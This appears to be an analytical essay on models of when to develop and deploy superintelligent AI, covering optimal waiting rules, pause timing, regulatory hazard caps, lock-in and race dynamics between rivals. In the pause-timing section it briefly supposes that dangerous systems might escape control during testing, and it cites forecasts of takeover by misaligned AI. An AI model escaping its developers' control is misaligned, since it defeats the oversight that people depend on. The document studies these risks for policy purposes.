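The argument for faster progress applies only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where this condition fails. The hazard is again technology multiplied by x, but x is now the danger that remains after safety tools and policies are applied. These tools and policies improve with calendar time, however fast technology grows, so x falls as 1/(1 + t)², while technology grows as (1 + t)^k.

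If k is 0.5, H is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5 percent. If faster progress raises k to 1.5, the hazard falls too slowly, so H is infinite and there is no chance of survival. If technology stopped at its starting level, H would be 1 and the chance of survival would be 37 percent. Stopping is the best choice here because the world keeps getting safer without new technology.

AI may be closer to this example than to the balanced case, since laws and international agreements take time to negotiate however fast AI improves. *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter *Faster, please!*, nevertheless applies the argument to AI alone. It argues that if reaching safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 shortens our exposure to the risks. This overlooks the possibility that rushing makes the steps more dangerous or leaves the last one unsafe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves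 think speeding up vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering viruses may well reduce risk more than changing the pace of all research. They also say their argument is not a case against regulating the use of risky technologies.

State risk from other sources can still be a reason to develop AI faster, if AI would remove that risk. Suppose the first superintelligent AI has a step risk of 10 percent and would end all other risks if it went well. If those other risks total 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year delay improves the chance of survival as long as it lowers the step risk below 9.1 percent. If they total 1 percent a year, the delay must lower the step risk below about 0.5 percent. *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, reports that he thought the risks of waiting were low compared with the step risk from AI, and so considered fast progress in computer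 hardware undesirable.

Unlike most single technologies, AI can also speed up research in many other fields. Slowing it down would delay some new threats, but also some protections against existing dangers, such as new vaccines. And if AI speeds up research on its own safety, the protections in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example would improve partly with technology instead of only with time, making faster progress less dangerous.

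## How much delay is worth while safety research catches up

Delaying a dangerous technology gives safety research time to make its launch less risky, but other things can go wrong during the wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom credits Damon Binder with a minimal model of this trade-off, published in 2021. The model treats the launch of a superintelligent AI as a single event that either kills everyone or leads to a safe and very good future.

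### The basic timing rule

Let P₀ be the risk that a launch today would end in catastrophe. Safety research lowers this risk at a rate s, so after t years it is P₀e^(−st). Meanwhile people face a background hazard m, the chance per year that something else kills them first. If life before the launch counts for little beside life after it, the aim is to maximise the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch:

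e^(−mt) · (1 − P₀e^(−st))

Suppose the launch risk has fallen to P. Waiting a little longer lowers it at a rate of sP a year, but uses up the remaining chance of success, 1 − P, at a rate of m a year. The gain and the loss are equal when sP = m(1 − P), so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P = m / (m + s)

If the risk is already lower than that, there is no reason to wait.

How much delay is worthwhile depends heavily on whose survival matters. People with an average of 40 years left to live face a risk of death of about 2.5 percent a year. For humanity as a whole, the table uses the Stern Review's extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. The table starts from a launch risk of 50 percent.

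| Safety progress (s) | Wait if m is 2.5% | Risk at launch | Wait if m is 0.1% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% a year | 3 years | 2.4% | 6 years | 0.1% |
| 25% a year | 7 years | 9.1% | 19 years | 0.4% |
| 10% a year | 9 years | 20% | 39 years | 1.0% |
| 5% a year | 8 years | 33% | 65 years | 2.0% |
| 1% a year | None | 50% | 170 years | 9.1% |

These rates compound continuously, so a rate of 100 percent lowers the risk by 63 percent in the first year.

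With the higher hazard, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is very fast, the risk falls to 2.4 percent after three years. A fourth year could remove at most those 2.4 points, and deaths from other causes would offset about that much. If progress is very slow, at 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting lowers the launch risk by only half a point, while people lose 2.5 percent of their 50 percent chance of success, or 1.25 points. In later years, the loss is even larger relative to the gain. Waits are longest when progress is about 8 percent a year. For humanity as a whole, an immediate launch would be best only if research lowered the risk by less than 0.1 percent a year.

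However good the research, waiting is worthwhile only up to a point. After t years, the chance of success is at most e^(−mt). If m is 2.5 percent, this falls below 50 percent after 28 years, so waiting longer would be worse than launching today at a 50 percent risk. If m is 0.1 percent, the limit is about 690 years.

Decision-makers with different background hazards will launch at different levels of risk. Suppose s is 10 percent and a government estimates that it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war. It would launch under this rule once the risk fell to 9.1 percent, although humanity would do better if it waited for 1 percent. A new safety method that cuts the risk from 15 to 5 percent could then increase the immediate danger, because the government would wait at 15 percent but launch at 5.

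### The 97 percent threshold

Bostrom applies this reasoning to the interests of people alive today. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If it succeeds, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching with a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

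(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent.

The 97 percent limit depends on the huge gain in lifespan and on treating every extra year as equally valuable. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent. Discounting future years at 3 percent a year would lower the limit from 97 to 44 percent, because a life expectancy of 1,400 years would be worth about 33 years of life today and one of 40 years about 18. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 72 percent.

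### How long existing people should wait

The choice between now and never leaves out the possibility of launching later. When Bostrom adds it, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + s)

where m₀ is the death rate before the launch, m₁ the death rate after a successful one, and ρ the discount rate. This is close to Binder's rule but also counts the years people live before the launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following waits without discounting. The rates here are yearly reductions, so 10 percent means that the risk falls by a tenth each year.

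| Safety progress | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% a year | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The 31 years corrects a misprint in the paper, which a reader found by rerunning the model.)

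Most of the waits are less than ten years, and launching can still be risky when they end. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent.

The next table starts from a risk of 50 percent and adds one change at a time. The last two columns include all the changes.

| Safety progress | No discounting | 3% discounting | Life also twice as good after launch | Extra years also worth less and less | Risk at launch |
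|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | None | 142 years | None | 1.9 years | 49.9% |
| 1% a year | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 50% a year | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
| 90% a year | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.3% |

When safety progress is fast, these changes barely matter. When it is slow, they can turn an immediate launch into a wait of decades.

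Discounting lengthens the wait because it removes most of the value of the centuries people might gain, but little of the value of the next few decades, which a failed launch would take away. But if life after the launch is much better, waiting also postpones the improvement. In the extreme case where life before the launch counts for almost nothing, a discount rate works exactly like an additional background hazard. In that case, with safety progress at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year, adding a 3 percent discount rate cuts the wait from 9 years to about 3.4 and raises the risk at launch from 20 to 35 percent.

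To include risk aversion, Bostrom assumes each extra year of life adds less value than the one before. He sets the curvature at 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. This is fairly mild, since someone with that curvature would accept a 40 percent risk of immediate death for the chance to double the discounted value of their remaining life. Bostrom thinks few people would accept a 50 percent risk of immediate death for the chance to double their remaining life, and that risk is not much higher.

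### Reaching the capability soon and pausing before deployment

The models so far assume that developers could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom also considers a version with two phases. Researchers can study only weaker systems until AGI exists, but then they can test AGI itself and use it to help with their work. He therefore assumes that the launch risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first three and a half months or so, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the following five years, and 2 percent after that.

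If AGI already existed, the best pause before deploying it would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. Each pause ends just as safety progress slows. A starting risk of 50 percent falls to about 26 percent over the first 1.3 years, and five more years would lower it only to 20 percent. In this model, that further reduction isn't worth five more years of ordinary deaths and postponed benefits, so the best choice is to launch at a 26 percent risk of extinction.

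In the model, it is also better to reach AGI sooner. Suppose AGI would normally take five years, with the launch risk falling by 5 percent a year, but developers could build it immediately. With a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The launch comes 3.7 years earlier than it would have without the acceleration or the pause. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version of the model, the launch date depends on the results of safety tests.

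Rushing to AGI makes sense only if developers can pause when they get there, and Bostrom notes that the leading company is at most a few months ahead of its competitors. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and seems pointless, people may be less willing to pause later. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance dangerously fast when it ends.

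The best length of a pause also depends on how many people die during it. If medicine could, without AGI, lower the death rate to the level it would reach after a successful AGI launch, the best pause for a starting risk of 50 percent would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent, it would be about 15 years. One reader objected that Bostrom never estimates the likelihood of such medical progress, which could change his conclusions considerably. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said progress had been slow.

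### Objections to counting only existing people

Most criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerns whose interests it counts. Jan Kulveit objected that measuring existing people's interests in years of healthy life leaves out much of what they want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this way of counting as a complete ethical view, but that it may be part of a better one, and he thinks it's worth finding out what each part implies. He added that concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, although concern for children favours waiting.

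That reply is reasonable, but even a small concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. One reader recalculated the waits for people who would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer for those who come later. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch drops from about 19 to 6 percent, and existing people's life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years. The short wait in this case is therefore best only for people who care almost exclusively about themselves and others already alive.

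Existing people also have conflicting interests. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch than young, comfortable people do. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens the best delay for society as a whole.

This assumes that the worst-off would get the new treatments. One reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got them. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours. Even if one person in a hundred got the treatments and everyone else still had 40 years left, the 97 percent threshold would fall to about 25 percent. Bostrom considers how the launch date affects different groups, but treats who would benefit most from a successful launch as outside the paper's scope. He also leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude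 to whoever controls the AI.

In one footnote, Bostrom treats a chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of the same share of the population, as Jones's models do. One reader objected that a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent very long lives would then be as good as one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. The reader thinks nearly everyone would find the first monstrous, and considers the second even worse.

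Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models include some of what the simple one omits. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. The critic answered that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. For example, with a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 5 percent a year, the model without discounting favours launching when the risk is still 32 percent. The critic is right that Bostrom has not answered this objection. His distinction between killing and allowing progress is also weaker than it looks, since developers who launch a system with that risk impose it on everyone else.

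Recalculating the wait each year won't postpone the launch forever if safety keeps improving as expected. The launch risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile stays the same while the actual risk falls, so after one year, a three-year wait becomes a two-year wait. Bostrom mentions that people might still keep putting off the launch for other reasons, for instance because an immediate danger always looks worse than a distant one.

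### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Binder's and Bostrom's rules assume that people know how quickly safety research lowers the risk. Gan asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this. The regulator wants to cap the monthly hazard of catastrophe and set a deadline for each stage of AI development so that a rival doesn't take the lead.

In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable systems, and safety research. This computing power doubles every six months. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard of every later system by e^(−S), so each 0.69 increase in S halves the hazard.

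Gan's main scenario is the AI Futures Project's 18-month run at full speed, which has a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The company can delay by up to 12 months before the deadline, so it has at most 30 months in total. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a hazard of 2.82 a month even if development stopped there. The hazard ceiling for three companies together is 0.0492 a month, about 57 times lower, so the company needs a safety knowledge level of ln 57, or about 4.05.

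If the company put all its computing power into safety research and that research were as productive as the scenario assumes, knowledge would grow by 0.236 a month. Reaching 4.05 would take 17.2 months, which is well within the 30 available. But if research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and no way of dividing the computing power could satisfy both limits. To have any chance of doing so, productivity must be at least

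4.05 / (0.236 × 30) ≈ 0.57

of the assumed value. The same calculation shows why the regulator needs a lower bound on productivity. If safety research might achieve next to nothing, the company might never learn enough to bring the final system below the ceiling, let alone do it by the deadline.

The company also needs computing power to develop the new systems, so meeting this condition isn't enough. Gan proposes that it spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follow the original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so capabilities research needs only 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent, and the rest can go to safety. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

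At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but the loss is uneven, since they get nothing for the first 30 months. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling throughout, which is hard to believe of a company with no sales unless someone else pays for the computing.

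If better evidence let the regulator rule out anything below the assumed productivity, the company would need only 7.5 months of pure safety research and could serve customers during the later development. The five-year cost of the promises would fall to 4.1 percent. The risk would still be about 8 percent, because the company would use the better evidence to serve customers sooner instead of making development safer.

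A monthly ceiling doesn't by itself guarantee a low total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a risk of 77 percent, so the two promises alone allow slightly more risk than full speed does in the main scenario. A ceiling can even increase the total risk if the company meets it by slowing down while safety research achieves little. Gan's version of such a rule delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. The 52-month delay raises the total risk by 20 percentage points compared with full speed, because people live with dangerous systems for much longer.

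### Whether to pause early or late

Gan also works out when a pause does the most good. The value of a short pause is the fraction by which a month of safety research lowers all later hazards, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard of keeping the present system for another month. At the beginning of the main scenario, with the usual amount of safety research, this comes to

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117

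Here 1.386 is the cumulative hazard for a 75 percent risk. The value of pausing falls as systems become more dangerous and less future hazard remains to prevent. It turns negative shortly before month 16 of the 18.

A 12-month pause at the start that moves the computing power for capability research to safety research lowers the total risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later pause of the same length lowers it further. Starting immediately is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. If half the knowledge also becomes useless as systems advance, the best pause starts just after month 9, but it reduces the risk only slightly, to 27 percent from the 30 percent left by an immediate pause.

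This seems to contradict Bostrom, who favours rushing to AGI and pausing there, but Gan and Bostrom make different assumptions. In Bostrom's models AI is dangerous only when developers deploy it, while in Gan's the danger builds up throughout development. Bostrom also assumes that safety research speeds up much more once researchers have AGI to study. Risk then falls by 70 percent a year instead of 5 percent, which means that research works more than twenty times as fast, compared with three times in Gan's version. If the most useful safety research has to wait for AGI, and developers can study AGI without much danger, a late pause is better. If dangerous systems might escape control during testing, the case for an early pause is much stronger.

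### What is known about the productivity of safety research

Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard of catastrophe. Amodei argues that today's AI models have made safety research much more productive, but a regulator can't derive a number from that. Jones faced the same problem when estimating how much to spend on safety. Researchers can count the dangerous behaviours they have removed from a system, but to estimate how much this lowers the chance of catastrophe, they must judge which failures would be fatal and how many remain hidden.

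The productivity of safety research in Gan's scenario is also a judgment. The AI Futures Project estimated that strict safety rules could lower the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats these rules as a 12-month pause and calculates that a month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard to produce that reduction. Both risk figures are guesses, and so are the 18 months of development and the year of permitted delay. Other forecasts are much lower. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophic outcomes.

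A lower risk at full speed wouldn't change the productivity limits of 0.57 and 0.69, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. The length of the development period has a larger effect on the value lost. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, Gan's plan would work at a productivity of 0.59, but it would lose 43 percent of the value of five years of services instead of 13 percent, because customers would get nothing for the first four years.

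A risk reduction of 8.3 percent a month amounts to 64 percent a year. If Bostrom's launch risk started at 75 percent and fell at that rate, the best wait for existing people, without discounting, would be 3.4 years. If safety research were only a quarter as productive, the best wait would be 8.4 years. Fairly large errors about research productivity therefore change the best wait by several years, even when people agree on the starting risk and whose lives count.

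Without good evidence on whether safety research works, we can compare the harm from waiting too long with the harm from launching too soon. Suppose we apply Binder's rule with a starting risk of 50 percent and a background hazard of 2.5 percent a year, and research either lowers the risk at a rate of 25 percent a year or does nothing. If research works, waiting 6.8 years raises the chance of success from 50 to 77 percent. If it does nothing, the same wait lowers the chance to 42 percent. Waiting 6.8 years is therefore better than launching immediately if research has more than about a 23 percent chance of working. Waiting is even more attractive if people can tell after a year or two that research is failing and launch then, since the delay would lower the chance of success by only a few percentage points.

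## Why stopping later can be harder than stopping now

Binder's and Bostrom's waiting rules and the developers' fourth premise all assume that development stops when the planner decides it should. The running example shows how much depends on this assumption.

Suppose the planner tries to stop after stage two, but the attempt fails with probability q and stage three goes ahead anyway. A successful stop is worth 106 and stage three is worth 98.1, so the situation after stage two is worth

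106 − 7.9q

A planner who has finished stage one can stop there with 103, or take stage two and survive it with a probability of 98 percent. Stage two is worth taking only if 0.98 × (106 − 7.9q) is more than 103, so q must be below about 11 percent. The limit is this low because stage two gains 0.88 if the later stop works and loses 6.86 if it fails. If stage three is more dangerous, the stop has to be more reliable:

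| Risk of stage three | Highest acceptable chance that stopping fails |
|---|---|
| 5% | 37% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 2% |

The decision to begin stage one is much less sensitive to the chance that stopping fails. Even if an attempt to stop after stage one can also fail with probability q, starting is better than never starting as long as q is below about 63 percent. Doubts about stopping are therefore mainly a reason not to begin the last stages before the danger, which is where the developers expect to stop.

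Those stages come late, and q may have grown by then. A ratchet effect is a process in which each step forward makes stopping harder, and it could happen in several ways.

### How a technology becomes entrenched

Some technologies become more attractive as more people use them. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) shows how this can commit a market to one technology for good. In one of its examples, technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises to 20 after a hundred adoptions. Technology B's payoff starts at 4 but would rise to 34 after a hundred. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever chooses B. A subsidy of just over 6 would persuade the first adopter to choose B, but after a hundred adoptions of A it would take more than 16.

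Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard case of such path dependence, where early and partly accidental choices determine later ones. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. David thought this had prevented a switch to a faster layout designed by August Dvorak. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor and that other tests had found little or no advantage. Their reply doesn't refute Arthur's mechanism, but it is a reason not to assume that people will stay with a much worse technology just because switching is costly.

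AI also has increasing returns. Revenue from customers pays for more chips, companies reorganise their work around the models, and the models help build their successors. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) discusses Anthony Aguirre's proposal to build narrower "tool AI" instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, suspects that this would sacrifice more of the benefits than its supporters hope. But if it is a good idea, switching will probably get harder every year, going by Arthur's arithmetic.

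In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that while a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so entrenched in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the most serious problem with the motor car was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. People had built their towns around the car by the time they understood its other harms.

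Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem and recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply after a mistake. For AI, this would mean maintaining alternatives, for example by requiring that hospitals and power grids can run without the newest models. Such precautions are easy to cut because they cost money every year and bring no visible benefit until someone needs them.

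### Investors, beneficiaries and knowledge

A halt also costs investors more once they have spent money they cannot recover. Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and will earn 120 if AI development continues, but nothing if it stops. Before construction, a halt costs the investor the expected profit of 20. Afterwards it costs 120, so the investor has six times as much reason to fight it. The same irreversibility underlies the Dixit–Pindyck rule that investors should hesitate before spending money they cannot get back. The example exaggerates the effect of a halt to development alone, because the data centre could still earn money by running existing models. A ban on using those models would destroy much more of its value.

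Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why such investors often win. A small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large public whose members each have little to gain. For example, doctors warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale, but the companies that sold the additive paid for much of the research defending it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. Organised beneficiaries are less of an obstacle when they have something else to sell. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer also had an organised industry behind them, but governments agreed to limit them in 1987, when substitutes were in sight and the largest producer, DuPont, had come to support limits.

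Knowledge is harder to deal with, because nobody can take it back once it has spread. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance about every eight months. At that rate, if the leaders paused, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent range of five to 14 months, so the project with a tenth of the computing power could take between 1.4 and 3.9 years.

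Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, which is a reason to start one early. Suppose a secret project has a thousandth of the computing power it would need to build a dangerous system with today's methods. Better algorithms would have to halve that requirement about ten times before the project could succeed. If a pause slows the halvings to one every 16 months, starting it today delays the project by about 13 years. If open research first continues at full speed for two years, three of the ten halvings will already have happened, and the pause will delay the project by only about nine years.

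Chips are much easier to control than ideas. Carlsmith points out that only a few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, can make the most advanced chips or the machines that make them, and that large data centres are hard to hide. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could therefore prevent anyone from building a catastrophic system for at least a few years, but probably not for decades. The main weakness of such a ban is verification. Under the treaty banning biological weapons, which had no effective inspections, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years.

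Some changes over time could make stopping easier. Carlsmith expects that political will could grow dramatically once AI starts to transform people's lives, and that AI could help inspectors monitor an agreement. So q may fall for political reasons while it rises for technical and economic ones, and no one has measured either effect. A planner who counts on the political change is assuming that it will come before the technical and economic changes make stopping too hard.

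### Putting it off until next month

A planner who is able to stop may still never do it. In *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), George Akerlof describes having to post a box of clothes from India to the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Every morning for more than eight months, he decided to send it the next day. He argues that a burden feels somewhat heavier now than an equal burden later, so a short delay always looks worthwhile, and the small losses from each delay add up.

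The same can happen with a pause. Suppose a pause would cost 10 whenever it starts, and each month of delay adds 0.3 to the expected loss from catastrophe. If immediate costs feel 5 percent larger to the planner than they are, waiting a month seems to save 0.5 and adds only 0.3 to the expected loss. The planner postpones, fully intending to start next month, and then faces the same choice again. After three years, the delays have added 10.8 to the expected loss, more than the pause would have cost. Bostrom's planner, whose launch date stays the same from year to year, avoids this only because it gives immediate costs no extra weight.

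People are much less likely to keep delaying if they know they will be tempted to delay again. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) distinguishes naive people, who believe they will act tomorrow, from sophisticated ones, who foresee the repeated temptation. In the example, a sophisticated planner would accept the loss of 0.3 from a one-month delay, but not the loss of 0.6 from a two-month delay. The planner would start the pause within a month, because the alternative to acting now is a long delay.

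Governments have put off destroying the last laboratory stocks of smallpox virus for decades. After the disease was eradicated, World Health Organization member states agreed to destroy the stocks. They set dates in the 1990s, moved the deadline to 2002, and then dropped it, and two laboratories still hold the virus. This may not be procrastination in Akerlof's sense, since each time some scientists argued that they needed the virus for research on vaccines and drugs. But outsiders can't distinguish a series of good reasons to wait from procrastination, and the people making the decision may not be able to either.

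### When rivals share the catastrophe

Competition can make stopping harder even for a developer who isn't tempted to procrastinate, because someone else may take the next step. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players, such as the United States and China, who are each about to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a prize V, of which the second player gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs are

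Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Going second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever V is more than I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the winner takes the whole prize, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs each player 200. Going first is better than going second for any prize above 12.5. With a prize of 40, going first has an expected value of −18 and going second −40, so both players rush to deploy even though they expect a loss. Tan calls this range of prizes the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5 to 62.5, above which the player who goes first can expect a gain. If one counts both players' losses, deployment is worthwhile only for prizes above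 112.5. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would raise that threshold to 1,012.5, but going first would still be better than going second for any prize above 12.5.

Tan concludes that a minor disaster would not stop the race. It might persuade both players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but the severity of a catastrophe, D, doesn't affect their choice. A disaster could still affect Tan's formula by making safe deployment look less likely. If the probability of safe deployment, π, fell from 80 to 40 percent, the threshold prize for racing would rise from 12.5 to 25, but players would still race for a prize of 40. A disaster might even speed up a player who believes its safety work is better than its rival's, because going first would then seem to protect everyone. Tan makes an exception for disasters severe enough to prompt new rules that change the payoffs.

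The argument's main weakness is its assumption that the rival is certain to deploy, which is why the payoff for going second includes the full risk of catastrophe. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than −18. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, and contrasts it with a 2025 RAND Corporation study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players can choose to cooperate before a race begins. In that study, cooperation is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Together, the two models suggest that agreement is easier before each side becomes convinced that the other will go ahead.

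The result also depends on who bears the loss. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of an AI race, developers who skip safety precautions move faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out only their own gains. If the loss in Tan's example fell only on the player who deployed, the threshold for going first would be 62.5 instead of 12.5, and it would rise with the size of the catastrophe. Fear of failure can restrain developers when they alone would suffer from it, but it restrains them much less when holding back doesn't protect them.

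Tan proposes two ways to restore this fear. A regulator could make developers deposit money that they would forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate. The sum at risk would have to be twice D to match what a planner would choose for both players. Tan admits this is impossible for a global catastrophe, though smaller deposits would still help. The second way is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the second player about 44 percent would end the rush to deploy at a loss. Both remedies need someone who can enforce them on both players, which is the hardest part in a race between states.

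### More competitors

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar result for firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. With more firms in the race, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. In an article from the authors' university (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains why firms keep racing at an expected loss once the market passes a critical size. A firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

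Stopping could also become harder if a period of free development attracts enough new firms to push the market above the critical size. Each firm would then prefer that nobody build AGI, but none would gain by dropping out. In the model, however, a firm that can credibly commit to a slower and safer course leads its competitors to slow down too.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. Gan divides the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario among three racing companies. If a common rule made all three develop at the pace best for them jointly, development would take 69 months and the risk would fall from 75 to 4.1 percent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway.

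In Gan's model, a catastrophe destroys what every company has at stake, but each company counts only its own share of the damage its speed causes. This alone doesn't explain the race. At Gan's assumed discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a company that counts a third of the hazard would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0075. At racing speed, a month's delay would lower it by 0.083, well above that threshold, so the rest of the pressure to race must come from the contest for commercial leadership. Gan chose the strength of that contest to produce the 18-month racing speed, so the 18 months are not a prediction. The model is therefore more informative about what a common rule could change than about how hard companies really race.

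One of Gan's results conflicts with the worry about spreading knowledge. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the jointly best pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Openness might therefore slow a race among the companies that take part, but also make it impossible to keep the knowledge from anyone else.

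Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms sometimes delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experiments, as the users in Keller and Rady's model do. But when being first is an advantage, competition can lead firms to deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are more similar.

### Whether rivals could stop together

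Carlsmith disputes the common view that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes to superintelligence, 60 percent if only your rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. To compare the choices, suppose surviving is worth 100 under your country's leadership, 40 under the rival's and 70 if neither dominates. Rushing is then worth 50 whatever the rival does. Going slowly is worth 63 if you expect the rival to go slowly too, but only 16 if you expect it to rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who will each help catch a stag only if they can rely on the others to help.

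The outcome then depends on how much each government trusts the other. With these numbers, a government should go slowly only if it is at least 72 percent sure that its rival will too. Carlsmith warns that treating the rival's defection as inevitable can make it so. The stag hunt also has limits as a model, because a government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush whatever anyone else does.

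Even rivals who could have stopped together may fail to do so in time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. A catastrophe would end both firms' profits, and is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. When the hazard is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable, but pacing is. In between, either can be stable, depending on how each firm expects the other to respond.

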